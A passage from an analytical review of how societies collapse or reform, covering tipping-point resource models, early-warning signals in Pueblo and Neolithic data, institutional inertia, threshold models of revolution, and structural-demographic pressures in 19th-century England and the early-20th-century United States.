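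The jump occurs only if people can keep up their harvest as the stock thins. In general, the resource tips when demand exceeds g(K + h)²/4K and recovers when demand is below gh. These two levels get closer as h rises, and they meet when h equals K. With h at 10, people notice scarcity early, the stock declines smoothly to zero as demand rises to 10, and it starts to recover as soon as demand drops below 10. Brander and Taylor's harvest, which falls in proportion to the stock, also prevents a jump. Hunters who have to search for scattered animals are closer to this case than a fishing crew that can find the last shoals.

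### How an unmanaged common tips

Dasgupta, Mitra and Sorger (2016), in *Harvesting the Commons*, asked when sensible people would drive a shared resource to collapse. In their model, each person harvests until taking more is no longer worth the cost. There are so many people that no one person's restraint would save the stock, so nobody holds back. The amount each person takes depends on the cost of harvesting and stays the same however little is left.

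With the values used above, regrowth cannot exceed 2.5 units a year. If each person takes 0.025 units a year, the resource can support at most 100 people. With 90 people, the stock would settle at about 6.6 units. Starting from a full stock, 101 people would exhaust the resource in 59 years and 110 people would exhaust it in 16.

A common can also tip when the number of people using it stays the same. A drought that reduced growth by a tenth would lower the limit from 100 people to 90. Better tools can lower it more. With one of the formulas Dasgupta and colleagues use for people's preferences, halving the cost of harvesting quadruples what each person takes, which would cut the limit from 100 to 25.

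As long as the resource can grow faster than people discount the future, they would all prefer to preserve it, yet they still ruin it. The result therefore doesn't depend on impatience, and it is a useful correction to accounts that blame collapse on short-sightedness.

If the harvesters can agree on a limit and enforce it, the decline becomes gradual. With 110 people who discount the future at 5 per cent a year, the stock shrinks to about half its full size under the best plan. Each person eventually settles at a harvest permanently 9 per cent smaller than they would like, instead of getting a full harvest for 16 years and then nothing. With a much larger population, a similar plan would save the resource but leave everyone poor.

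Dasgupta and colleagues say that abrupt change is to be expected in "a sharp model". Their model changes more abruptly than most real cases because it assumes that the last tree is as easy to harvest as the first.

### Slower recovery as a warning

Tipping points are hard to predict from the average stock, so ecologists look at how quickly a system recovers from small shocks. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2023), in *Tipping Point Detection and Early-Warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, compare the system to a ball in a well. Far from a tipping point, the sides are steep and the ball rolls back quickly after a nudge. As the tipping point approaches, the well becomes shallower and the ball returns more slowly, which is called critical slowing down.

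In the harvested-resource model, a small departure from the stable stock shrinks at the rate

λ = (0.2R − 0.9) × R/(R + 1)

The recovery rate λ is 0.81 a year when demand is 1, and zero at the tipping point, where R is 4.5. After one year, a fraction a = e^(−λ) of any departure from equilibrium remains. This fraction is also the autocorrelation, the correlation between one year's value and the next. If independent random shocks with variance v arrive every year, the stock's variance V satisfies V = a²V + v, so V = v/(1 − a²). Slower recovery therefore raises both the autocorrelation and the variance.

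| Total demand | Years to undo half of a small shock | Autocorrelation | Variance, as a multiple of v |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 1.2 |
| 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.57 | 1.5 |
| 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.67 | 1.8 |
| 3.0 | 8.3 | 0.92 | 6.5 |

Most of the change comes late. If demand grows by 1 per cent a year, it takes 18 years to rise from 2.5 to 3, and less than one more year to reach the tipping point. Eighteen yearly observations are too few to estimate a variance well, so people might confirm the warning only when it was too late to be useful.

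### Eight centuries of Pueblo building

The best data for testing this idea on a past society are tree-ring dates from roof beams in the US Southwest, which show when the trees were felled. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, counted these dates for each year from about AD 500 to 1300. Building boomed and slumped repeatedly, and the slumps coincided with the break-up of communities and with new styles of house and pottery. The team identified five such transformations.

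They suspected that what tipped was people's acceptance of their way of life. In their model, the average attitude A runs from −1, when everyone is content, to +1, when everyone wants change:

A(this year) = tanh(P + c × A(last year) + a random shock)

P is how serious people's problems seem, and c is now the pressure to agree with one's neighbours. Tanh converts any number to one between −1 and +1. If c is 2 and there are no shocks, the discontented share rises from 2 per cent when P is zero to 15 per cent when P is 0.53, then jumps to 99 per cent if P rises any further. The share would drop back only if P fell below −0.53. If c is 1 or less, opinion changes smoothly. Conformity therefore plays the same role here as the steady harvest does in the resource model.

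Scheffer and colleagues could not measure the attitudes of eighth-century farmers, so they assumed that unrest and uncertainty would affect how many trees people cut. They excluded the slumps themselves, removed the slow trend from each period's counts, and measured autocorrelation and variance in a moving window, usually 60 years long. Both measures rose before four of the five transformations. When the team compared the increases in autocorrelation with those in 1,000 randomised versions of the data, the combined probability of getting such a result by chance was 0.0038.

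Climate alone does not explain the pattern. Every period had spells of poor conditions for maize, often without a slump, and building was already declining before the drought of the mid-1100s. This fits Tainter's suggestion that Chaco was overstretched before its drought began. Other archaeologists have found that violence increased towards the end of three of the periods.

The exception is the last transformation, when all the remaining farmers left the Four Corners region in the late thirteenth century. The signals were erratic in the decades before they left. Scheffer and colleagues attribute the departure to outside causes, including a severe downturn in climate, but admit that the final period may be too short for their method. Either way, the signals preceded changes that were mostly transitions but did not appear before the event that most resembled a collapse.

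Some of the rising signals also have a simpler explanation. The team searched for them in periods when building was increasing, and larger counts are less noisy in proportion to their size. Suppose real building activity always varies by 30 per cent around its average, with an autocorrelation of 0.5, and chance decides which beams survive. If archaeologists find an average of four beams a year, the counts will have an autocorrelation of about 0.13 and a standard deviation of 2.3. With 40 beams a year, these figures rise to 0.39 and 13.6, even though society is no more fragile. The randomised versions do not rule this out, because randomising spreads the noise evenly over the period.

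### Neolithic Europe

*European Neolithic societies showed early warning signals of population collapse* (Downey, Haas and Shennan, 2016) looked for the same signals among Europe's early farmers, between about 8,000 and 4,000 years ago. The team used the number of radiocarbon dates as a guide to population, as Riris and colleagues later did. Populations in nine regions had grown rapidly after farming arrived and then collapsed. Autocorrelation and variance rose before the collapse in seven of the nine. Downey told the University of Maryland that, as far as the team knew, nobody had found such signals in human populations before, mainly because the method needs so much data.

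The timing makes these signals hard to use. According to IFLScience's *Warning signs detected for collapse of ancient populations*, the population around what is now Paris crashed about 6,225 years ago, and warning signs appeared about 6,800 and 6,300 years ago. The earlier sign came nearly six centuries before the crash, longer than most states in the historical samples lasted.

Radiocarbon dating could also have created some of the pattern. EARTH Magazine's *From boom to bust in Neolithic Europe* mentions that it can produce false peaks and troughs. The uncertainty in each date also makes neighbouring years look alike, even if the population was changing quickly. Downey and colleagues simulated these errors, along with biased sampling and the decay of older remains, and concluded that they were unlikely to explain the signals. Their defence is reasonable, but depends on how well the simulations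 match the real errors.

Independent evidence that the crashes happened is mixed. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* compares the radiocarbon record with the proportion of young people in cemeteries. Both show growth after farming arrived, but the later dip in the cemetery data is not statistically significant. *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin linked to evidence of the Neolithic decline* reports clearer evidence of a decline there between 2900 and 2500 BC, when pollen shows that forest grew back. But that was more than a thousand years after the crash that Downey's team studied.

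### Mesa Verde and Zuni

*Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation* (Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues, 2016) compares two neighbouring regions of the US Southwest, Mesa Verde and Zuni, to see whether the signals before a mild change differ from those before a severe one. Droughts affected both regions in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. Between about 1260 and 1300, everyone in the Zuni region moved from small clustered houses into planned towns of 200 to 1,500 rooms, with no sign of violence. At Mesa Verde, people built towers and defensive walls, some villages suffered violence, and by 1300 the whole population of perhaps 25,000 had left.

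The team grouped more than 2,500 surveyed dwellings into settlements and divided the period into 50-year steps. For each step they calculated the coefficient of variation in settlement size (the standard deviation divided by the average). The coefficient rose sharply before both transformations and peaked higher at Mesa Verde. Variation in the size of public plazas also increased greatly at Mesa Verde but hardly changed at Zuni.

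Spielmann and colleagues suggest that Zuni's religious and political institutions helped people manage the change. During the thirteenth century, the share of Zuni's communal buildings designed for small, exclusive groups fell from 47 per cent to zero. At Mesa Verde it stayed between 44 and 50 per cent, and rival ceremonial buildings appeared in different places, which may indicate factions. The difference in institutions is a plausible reason for the different outcomes, but comparing two regions is not enough to establish it, and the last Mesa Verde figure comes from only 18 buildings.

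The rise in settlement variation may have been the start of the change rather than a warning of it. Ten villages with 20 rooms each have a coefficient of variation of zero. If one of them grows to 200 rooms, the coefficient rises to 1.4. At Zuni, the peak came from the first few large villages, early examples of the towns that everyone soon moved into. At Mesa Verde, people were already leaving when plaza sizes became more varied.

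The Mesa Verde result and the missing signal before the Four Corners departure concern the same emigration, but they come from different measurements. Spielmann's team compared settlements of different sizes within each 50-year step, while Scheffer's tracked yearly changes in building across a wider area. A region could become more divided without its total building activity becoming more erratic, so the two results may not conflict. Researchers who can choose among several signals are also more likely to find one that rose.

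### Hindsight and false alarms

All three studies started with societies already known to have changed or collapsed. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed why this selection matters. They simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a threshold, and kept its environment constant so it never approached a tipping point. Of 1,000 simulated populations, 266 collapsed by chance alone.

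These unlucky populations were more likely than the rest to show rising variance and autocorrelation beforehand. To cross the threshold by chance, a population needs several bad steps in a row, and such a run looks like slow recovery. Ending the data just before the threshold did not remove the effect. Scheffer's team also left out the slumps, so their results could have the same bias.

The studies also did not measure how often the signals appear when no collapse follows. Suppose that one society in twenty will collapse in the next century, and that the signals appear in seven-ninths of those, as in Neolithic Europe, and in three-tenths of the others. Out of 1,000 societies, 39 would show the signals and collapse, while 285 would show them and survive. Only 12 per cent of warnings would then be followed by a collapse.

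In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) compared temperature records from honeybee colonies that later collapsed with records from colonies that survived. The expected signs of critical slowing down appeared but did little to distinguish the two groups. A fall in average temperature distinguished them slightly better. Archaeologists with one count a year, or one every 50 years, are unlikely to do better than beekeepers, who can record temperatures many times a day.

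Published results give a much more favourable impression. Dakos and colleagues reviewed 229 papers that applied such signals to real data, from lakes to financial markets. About 68 per cent reported success and 3 per cent reported failure. The reviewers warn that most of the tests were run after the outcome was known and that journals are more likely to publish positive results.

### Sudden change without a tipping point

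Critical slowing down also occurs before some gradual changes. In the harvested-resource model with h at 10, recovery slows to nothing as demand approaches 10, but the stock declines smoothly, without a jump. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) describes a grazing model in which variance and autocorrelation rise without a tipping point. These signals therefore cannot show whether a society faces sudden collapse or gradual decline.

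Some abrupt changes give the opposite signal or none. In another model that Boettiger and colleagues discuss, the variance of a prey population falls as predators push it towards extinction. A large shock can also tip a system that is far from its limit. With demand at 2.5, the harvested resource would recover from a fire that destroyed half of it, but not from one that destroyed 70 per cent, and it would behave the same way before either fire. The Peruvian slave raids on Easter Island were a shock of this kind.

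A society with only one stable state can also run into trouble abruptly. *The Invisible Cliff* models a farming population that settles empty land and grows until food runs short. People live comfortably for a long time and then pass quickly into lasting deprivation, and they have few ways to foresee this more than several generations ahead. Steady growth explains much of this pattern. A population growing by 2 per cent a year doubles in 35 years, so 70 years before it reaches the limit of its land, it is using only a quarter of that land. The change from plentiful land to hunger can therefore happen within one lifetime.

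## Institutional inertia: what it delays and what it makes worse

Institutional inertia is the tendency of rules, organisations and habits to persist after the conditions that suited them have changed. It can keep people from changing their ways in time even when they see trouble coming. There is better evidence that it prolongs suffering than that it turns slow pressure into sudden disaster, which writers on collapse often blame it for.

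### Four sources of inertia

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, defines path dependence narrowly as a process in which each step along a path makes another step in the same direction more likely. He illustrates it with an urn holding one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The share of red balls settles at a level that can be anywhere from almost none to almost all. If the first ball drawn is red, red has a 75 per cent chance of ending up in the majority. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, another draw changes the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

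Institutions can become fixed in a similar way if they are expensive to set up, if people get better at using them with practice, or if everyone gains from doing what others do. People also tend to back whichever option they expect to win. The economic historian Douglass North gave the example of a society whose rules reward piracy, where people will invest in becoming good pirates and then have little reason to want new rules.

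The economists Liebowitz and Margolis objected that markets seldom get stuck with an inferior option, because investors can profit by backing a better one. Pierson replies that nobody can patent a better political institution and profit from it. His reply is convincing for governments, where competition is weak and politicians rarely plan far ahead. But the term "path dependence" is now used loosely. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, complains that it covers almost any process in which someone finds increasing returns.

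Vested interests are a second source of inertia. If a rule takes one coin a year from each of a million households and shares the money among 100 merchants, each merchant gains 10,000 coins a year and will fight to keep the rule, while no household has much reason to fight it. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) that stable countries gradually accumulate interest groups like these merchants. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson add in *Why Nations Fail* (2012) that rulers may block changes that would enrich their country if they fear losing power. Emperor Francis I of Austria, for instance, opposed railways because he thought they might bring revolution.

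People also hold on to things because of the money or labour they have already spent on them, even though they cannot recover it, which is known as the sunk-cost effect. Mascareño (2022) notes in *Critical Transitions in Ecosystems and Society* that researchers who study animal behaviour call it the Concorde effect. It is named after the supersonic airliner that Britain and France kept funding long after its commercial prospects had faded.

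Finally, a government can last because its opponents hide what they think. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses Iran as its main example. A CIA study in September 1977 described the country as an island of stability, and sixteen months later the Shah fled. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted that it would succeed. As late as December 1978, his aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

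### From slow pressure to sudden change

The argument that inertia makes change sudden has three premises: pressure builds while the arrangement stays the same, something stops people from adjusting gradually, and that obstacle then gives way all at once. In *Social Transformation and Its Human Costs in the Prehispanic U.S. Southwest*, Hegmon, Peeples and colleagues (2008) compare this to a forest where crews put out every small fire, so dead wood accumulates until a fire starts that nobody can put out.

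Any of the premises can be false. Pressure sometimes eases, as when a drought ends or an enemy withdraws. Institutions also seldom block change completely, since people can move away, evade taxes or trade illegally while the official rules stay the same.

The third premise is the weakest, because many obstacles wear away slowly. Canals silt up one at a time, and attachment to a grand building may fade after its builders die. An obstacle is more likely to fail all at once if people stay mainly because others are staying. If traders use a market because that is where the customers are, each departure gives the rest another reason to leave. Fear of being alone in opposing a government works the same way. Vested interests can give way slowly or suddenly, since a ruling group may concede power in stages or cling to it until the army deserts.

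Mascareño argues more generally that habits which once helped a society can wear down its resilience until a minor disturbance is enough to tip it. Mascareño puts this in political terms as "too much control leads to revolution". The argument is conceptual and includes no measurements of how often this happens.

### Settlements that cost too much to leave

Janssen, Kohler and Scheffer, in *Sunk-Cost Effects Made Ancient Societies Vulnerable to Collapse*, ask why people would stay in a place while its resources ran out. They start from the model of a harvested resource with two stable states and add people who are reluctant to abandon a settlement they have invested heavily in. Families in a hamlet of simple houses leave when harvests decline, but families who have built an impressive village stay, and the resource keeps shrinking.

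The longer people wait to leave, the more depleted the resource becomes and the more of them have to go before it can recover. This example uses the earlier values for the resource, with total demand at 3.1, slightly above the tipping point. If people begin to leave when each of them gets 80 per cent of the harvest they want, the resource recovers once just over 3 per cent have gone. If they wait until they get 50 per cent, 42 per cent have to go, and if they wait until they get 20 per cent, 61 per cent have to go. The harvest takes only about 12 years to fall from 80 to 50 per cent of what people want.

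Janssen and colleagues use evidence from the Pueblo settlements of the Mesa Verde region, where villages lasted longer than hamlets when resources ran short. They think sunk costs may help explain the delay.

There are other explanations, though. A family that leaves a good stone house has to build another, and a perfectly rational family would take that future work into account. Larger settlements also take longer to empty by chance. If every household has a 5 per cent chance of leaving each year, a hamlet of two households will be empty after about 30 years on average, and a village of 50 after nearly 90. Villages may also have been safer in wartime. The Pueblo evidence is therefore compatible with the sunk-cost effect but is a weak test of it.

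Janssen and Scheffer (2004) use the same idea to explain why overexploitation seems more common among ancient societies that built larger structures. But this pattern may appear because large ruins attract more archaeologists. Easter Island, the most famous supposed case of monument builders ruining themselves, probably had no crash before Europeans arrived. Janssen and colleagues say they are "not peddling a new universal theory", and their mechanism remains a plausible reason why some societies leave too late.

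### Rigidity and suffering in the Southwest

In a rigidity trap, tight integration and suppressed innovation keep a failing arrangement in place. The ecologist C. S. Holling and colleagues wrote that any novelty in such a trap "is either smothered or sees its inventor ejected". Hegmon and colleagues compared three farming societies in the US Southwest to test whether more rigid societies come to worse ends.

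The Mimbres region of New Mexico had about 5,600 people. Around 1130 many of them left their villages for small hamlets, and others moved away. Some villages emptied abruptly, but people were living in many of them again within 50 to 100 years.

The Mesa Verde region had about 30,000 people in the thirteenth century. Attackers massacred at least 41 people at the village of Castle Rock Pueblo. In the most densely settled part of the region, some 10,000 people remained in 1260 and almost none in 1280.

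There were more than 40,000 Hohokam, and their canals around what is now Phoenix watered more than 16,000 acres. Skeletons from Pueblo Grande, a large settlement there, show anaemia, bone loss and short lives. The population declined gradually, mainly because more people were dying, and by 1450 the canal system was gone.

Hegmon and colleagues ranked the three societies on 20 variables, ten for how severe each transformation was and ten for how rigid the society had been beforehand. Ranks ran from 1 (mildest or least rigid) to 3, and tied societies received the same score.

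Four of the rigidity variables measure integration. One is the share of people living in settlements of 50 or more, which was about 50 per cent for the Mimbres, 30 per cent for Mesa Verde and over 90 per cent for the Hohokam. Three measure hierarchy, including whether walls kept people out of public buildings and whether some of the dead received special burials. The last three measure conformity through the variety of pottery and house plans. The overall averages below are the published ones, and the rest come from the individual scores.

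| | Mimbres | Mesa Verde | Hohokam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Rigidity, overall** | **1.5** | **2.0** | **2.5** |
| Integration | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Hierarchy | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Conformity | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| **Severity, overall** | **1.4** | **2.1** | **2.4** |
| Scale and displacement | 1.4 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Cultural change | 1.4 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Physical suffering | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Abruptness (part of scale and displacement) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

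The more rigid the society, the more severe its transformation and the more its people suffered, as the theory predicts. But more rigid societies did not end more quickly. The Hohokam, the most rigid, declined gradually, while the Mimbres, the least rigid, tied with Mesa Verde for the most abrupt ending. Leaving abruptness out of the severity scores widens the differences between the three societies, with averages of 1.2 for the Mimbres, 2.1 for Mesa Verde and 2.6 for the Hohokam.

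Hegmon and colleagues suggest that the Hohokam declined slowly because they had few places to go. People from Mesa Verde had contacts in other regions and could move there when life became unbearable. The Hohokam had once belonged to a wide trading network, but it had dissolved before their last period began. They also could not relocate their canals, which depended on nine natural reefs in the Salt River. Hunger probably made them more cautious as well, since malnourished farmers cannot risk a failed experiment. If this is right, the sudden emptying of Mesa Verde was partly an escape from the kind of hardship that the Hohokam, unable to leave, endured for generations.

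It is uncertain whether the Hohokam decline was gradual. Paul Fish warns that the dates for the last Hohokam years are too poor to show how fast the decline happened, and Hegmon and colleagues allow that bad conditions may have brought on its final stage in some areas.

The match between rigidity and severity is also weaker than it looks. Two unrelated rankings of three societies would agree completely by chance one time in six. The scores are coarse, turning populations of 5,600, 30,000 and 40,000 into 1, 2 and 3 as if the gaps between them were equal. The Hohokam have no score for three of the four measures of cultural change. On the seven severity measures available for all three societies, Mesa Verde and the Hohokam score almost the same, at 2.3 and 2.4.

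Some of the measures also overlap. Endemic illness counts towards the severity of the Hohokam transformation, though people were ill long before it, and the researchers also say that enduring such hardship can be a sign of rigidity. A large population raises the severity score directly and probably raises the integration score too, because bigger populations tend to have bigger settlements.

The most awkward result is that the Hohokam score lowest on conformity, which Hegmon and colleagues consider close to the definition of a rigidity trap. The Hohokam's high overall score comes entirely from integration and hierarchy, which are much the same as what Tainter calls complexity. The finding could equally mean that larger and more hierarchical societies had worse endings, whether or not they suppressed new ideas.

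### How a small change can set off a large one

Hidden discontent offers the clearest route from slow pressure to sudden change. The mathematics comes from *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978), which describes a hypothetical crowd of 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

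If a single threshold changes from 1 to 2, the same person still breaks a window, but nobody has a threshold of 1, so the riot ends with one rioter. A newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as respectable citizens watching a troublemaker, although the crowds are almost identical.

In general, if F(r) is the share of people whose threshold is at most r, the share rioting at each step is

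r(next) = F(r(now))

and the riot stops growing where F(r) = r. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As their standard deviation rises to about 12.2, the number of rioters creeps up to six. Slightly beyond that, it jumps to nearly 100. The average person's willingness to riot has not changed at all.

Chance matters a great deal in this model. If thresholds are evenly spread through a city and crowds of 100 gather at random, about half the crowds will have at most one rioter, because they happen to lack someone with a threshold of 0 or 1.

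Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, show that some of this fragility comes from assuming that people follow their thresholds exactly. They let people act slightly at random. In one setting, someone whose threshold is one above the current number of rioters still has a 45 per cent chance of joining, so a single gap no longer reliably stops a riot. This randomness removed most of the unpredictability, though it could also start a riot in a crowd where nobody was willing to go first. The case of one changed threshold is therefore extreme, but a crowd's average opinion remains a poor guide to what it will do.

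Kuran explains where political thresholds might come from. People gain by siding publicly with whoever seems strong, but they dislike misrepresenting their own views. In a simple version of the equations, x is how much someone privately wants change, from 0 to 1, S is the share of people who openly oppose the government, and p is the penalty for opposing it. Opposition is worth S + x − p to that person, and loyalty is worth (1 − S) + (1 − x). He or she will speak out when

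S > 1 − x + p/2

Suppose everybody wants complete change, so x is 1, and the penalty p is 0.5. Each person will wait until a quarter of the population is in open opposition, so nobody speaks, and the government seems to have everyone's support. If the penalty falls to zero, a single protester is enough to bring out everyone else. Public opinion then appears to reverse completely, although nobody has changed their mind.

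Two later models apply this to how power is organised. In Rubin's *Centralized Institutions and Cascades* (2014), rulers who can impose several kinds of punishment at once, such as legal, economic and religious ones, are better at suppressing dissent after small shocks but also more likely to face massive cascades of change. Makowsky and Rubin, in *An Agent-Based Model of Centralized Institutions, Social Network Technology, and Revolution*, likewise found that centralisation made simulated citizens hide their views more and led to larger cascades. The citizens hid their views less when their social networks reached further. Both models support the claim that blocking small changes can lead to a large one, at least when fear blocks the small changes.

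### Eastern Europe in 1989

The communist governments of Eastern Europe are the best-known modern example. In Leipzig, East Germany, several thousand people marched in late September 1989, about 70,000 on 9 October and more than 100,000 a week later. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November. *Now out of Never* (Kuran, 1991) explains that East Europeans had hidden their dislike of these governments so well that they misled even themselves about the chances of a successful uprising. Once enough of them lost their fear, opposition could grow explosively.

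Some of their discontent had been visible, however. East Germans had risen in 1953 and Hungarians in 1956, and millions of Poles had joined the independent trade union Solidarity in 1980 and 1981. By 1989 Soviet policy had changed, and Mikhail Gorbachev's government was no longer willing to send tanks to keep its allies in power. In the equation above, this is a fall in p rather than a discovery about x. People may have known well what their neighbours thought and been waiting to learn what Moscow would do.

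The historian Stephen Kotkin gives protesters much less credit. According to The New York Review of Books, he argues that, outside Poland, the communist establishment brought down its own system, and he calls East Germany "a Ponzi scheme that fell in a bank run". The reviewer finds this stridently revisionist. Yet both accounts can be partly right, because a bank run is also a threshold process, in which depositors withdraw their money because others are doing so. Officials likewise had reason to watch whether their colleagues were still loyal.

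The order of events is a rough test of whether more rigid governments fell faster. Timothy Garton Ash, a historian who witnessed the revolutions, joked that the change took ten years in Poland, ten months in Hungary, ten weeks in East Germany and ten days in Czechoslovakia. Polish and Hungarian leaders were more willing to negotiate, while those in East Berlin and Prague resisted reform, which fits the claim that inertia makes change sudden. But the later revolutions also had the earlier ones as examples. Czechs who had seen the Berlin Wall open would have needed less courage to protest than Poles did in 1980, even if the Czechoslovak government had been no more rigid.

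The political change of 1989 in Eastern Europe was very fast but mostly peaceful, whereas the Hohokam decline was slow and miserable, so sudden change is not necessarily severe. Roberts (1991), in *Civil Resistance in the East European and Soviet Revolutions*, attributes the end of communist rule mainly to civil resistance, most of it nonviolent. Romania was the exception, with more than a thousand deaths. The economic losses of the following years belong largely to the history of reform.

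Threshold theories are hard to test because nobody can observe the thresholds beforehand. Kuran chooses to study only revolutions that came as a surprise, and accepts that other large changes happen gradually. This is a reasonable way to learn how surprises occur, but it has the same selection problem as studies that begin with known collapses.

### When inertia helps

Much of what looks like inertia is useful. People who keep an old arrangement also keep their skill in using it, and they can rely on others to follow the same rules. Roman officials and the Senate kept working in Italy after the last western emperor, which softened the political loss. A constitution that requires a two-thirds vote for amendments will block some good reforms but also stop a narrow majority from abolishing elections.

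Old habits can also help people adapt. *Critical perspectives on historical collapse* introduces 12 case studies of societies under stress, of which seven suffered severe transformation and five overcame breakdown. The cases are too few and too deliberately chosen to show how often societies overcome breakdown. When environmental crises struck during the last thousand years, people drew on traditional knowledge to judge new information.

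Even the Hohokam, whose system eventually failed badly, may have benefited from their rigidity. Their canals protected them against swings in rainfall, and the system fed people for much of the roughly 300-year period that ended in their decline. The comparable periods lasted about 130 years for the Mimbres and 100 for Mesa Verde, though the comparison is rough because archaeologists define these periods by changes in buildings and pottery.

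Whether delay does harm depends on the burden that change imposes. In a hypothetical example, conditions drift by one unit a year for a century, and each reform imposes a fixed burden of 10, for planning and disputes, plus the square of the distance it has to cover. Because the distance is squared, large changes are disproportionately burdensome.

| Years between reforms | Number of reforms | Cost of each | Total cost |
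| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 11 | 1,100 |
| 4 | 25 | 26 | 650 |
| 20 | 5 | 410 | 2,050 |
| 100 | 1 | 10,010 | 10,010 |

Some inertia is best here, since reform every four years costs less than constant adjustment, while waiting a century costs far more. If the cost of a reform rose only in proportion to its distance, a single reform at the end would have the lowest cost, at 110. The table leaves out the harm done by outdated rules in the meantime, which for the Hohokam probably outweighed every other cost.

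It also assumes that conditions keep drifting in the same direction. Droughts usually end, so farmers who abandoned their fields after every second dry year would often still be resettling when the rain returned.

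## Planned change of economic systems: reforms that worked and reforms that did not

Governments sometimes change a strained system deliberately, and a few have done so before it broke down. Historians who compare such reforms often start from structural-demographic theory, an account of how political pressure builds. The sociologist Jack Goldstone set it out in *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991), and Peter Turchin later extended it.

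### How the pressure builds

When a population grows faster than its economy, wages fall. Landowners and employers profit from the cheap labour, so rich families multiply and more of their children want high office, but the number of offices hardly changes. If there are 100 posts and the number of contenders doubles from 120 to 240, the number who miss out rises from 20 to 140. Turchin calls this surplus of contenders elite overproduction. Some of the losers turn against the government and look for followers among the poor. The rich also use their influence to keep their taxes low, which leaves the state short of money when it most needs it.

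Goldstone combined these pressures into a political stress indicator:

psi = popular distress × competition among elites × the state's financial distress

Food prices and real wages (wages adjusted for prices) measure popular distress, and university admissions measure competition among elites. Psi multiplies these two terms by a third, the state's financial distress, so it rises eightfold if all three double, but only fourfold if the first two double while the state's finances stay sound.

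According to *Regime change in a model for political opinion dynamics* (2026), unrest often returns every few centuries, and the theory rests on statistical patterns in historical data. *Circulation of Elites in an Adaptive Network Model* (2025) points out that it is still largely unclear how individual behaviour produces those patterns. The theory also doesn't explain why one crisis ends in civil war and another in reform.

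Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) took up that last question in *Crises Averted*, using four unusually mild cases from their Crisis Database: Rome from 494 to 287 BC, England from 1819 to 1838, Russia under Alexander II from 1855 to 1881, and the United States from 1914 to 1939.

### England after Peterloo

In August 1819 a large crowd met at St Peter's Field in Manchester to demand the reform of Parliament, and mounted yeomen killed about 15 of them. Manchester had no seats in Parliament, while landlords controlled the seats of almost empty towns. The population of England and Wales nearly tripled from 5.7 million in 1750 to 16.5 million in 1850, and farm wages lagged behind. Farm labourers rioted across the south in 1830, and by 1831 poor relief took a third of government spending, excluding debt repayments.

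The Reform Act of 1832 abolished many of the empty seats and gave the vote to more of the middle class. Goldstone thinks England might have had a revolution if King William IV had backed the opponents of reform and imposed censorship, as Charles X did in France in 1830 shortly before losing his throne.

Parliament limited children's hours in textile mills in 1833 and in 1846 repealed the Corn Laws, which had kept bread expensive. But it three times rejected the People's Charter, an 1838 demand for votes for all men. The reform of 1867 gave the vote to many working men in the towns, and the rest waited until 1884 or 1918. Hoyer and colleagues are wrong to say that it gave every man the vote. The Poor Law of 1834 pushed people who asked for help into workhouses, and spending on relief fell by about a third within a few years, although Hoyer and colleagues describe the law as an attempt to increase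 support for the poor.

Davis and Feeney (2017), in *Explaining British Political Stability After 1832*, measured the unrest by searching The Times archive for reports of deadly political violence. They read 2,217 of the almost 50,000 items the search returned, found 145 that were relevant, and scaled up from this sample to the full set. The results are rough, but the fall in deadly political violence in Britain after the 1830s is too large to be an accident of sampling.

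### The United States from the coalfields to the New Deal

American industry grew enormously after the Civil War, and the number of millionaires and college enrolment both soared. But industrial workers worked long hours in dangerous conditions, and their wages grew more slowly than the economy. Strikes turned violent, most notoriously in Colorado, where coal miners fought company guards and the state militia in 1913 and 1914.

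The federal government had begun to change course in 1902, when President Theodore Roosevelt mediated a coal strike in Pennsylvania with the help of the banker J. P. Morgan. A 1908 law let injured railway workers claim compensation. Congress introduced a lasting income tax in 1913, and Henry Ford doubled his factory workers' pay in 1914. John D. Rockefeller Jr., a part-owner of the Colorado mines, came to accept a limited form of collective bargaining after the bloodshed there. During the Depression, Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal added public works, old-age pensions, unemployment insurance and, in 1935, a firm legal right to join a union.

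Hoyer and colleagues credit several measures with easing the pressure, some of them ugly. Congress sharply restricted immigration in 1924, which reduced competition for jobs. Leading universities tightened admissions in the 1920s, largely on grounds of class and ethnicity, which reduced the supply of would-be elites.

The table shows some of these trends. The figures for violence and student numbers come from Davis and Feeney, the income figures from tax-based estimates by the economists Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez, and the union figures from official statistics.

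| Place | Indicator | Earlier | Later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | Reports of fatal political violence per year | 11.5 in the 1830s | None in the samples for the 1840s |
| Ireland | Reports of fatal political violence per year | 33.6 in the 1830s | 24.9 in the 1840s |
| England | New students at Oxford and Cambridge | Doubled between 1800 and 1820 | Rose again in the 1850s |
| United States | Share of income going to the richest 1% | 18% in 1913 | 24% in 1928, about 12% around 1950 |
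| United States | Union members | 5 million in 1920 | Under 4 million in 1929, nearly 9 million in 1940 |

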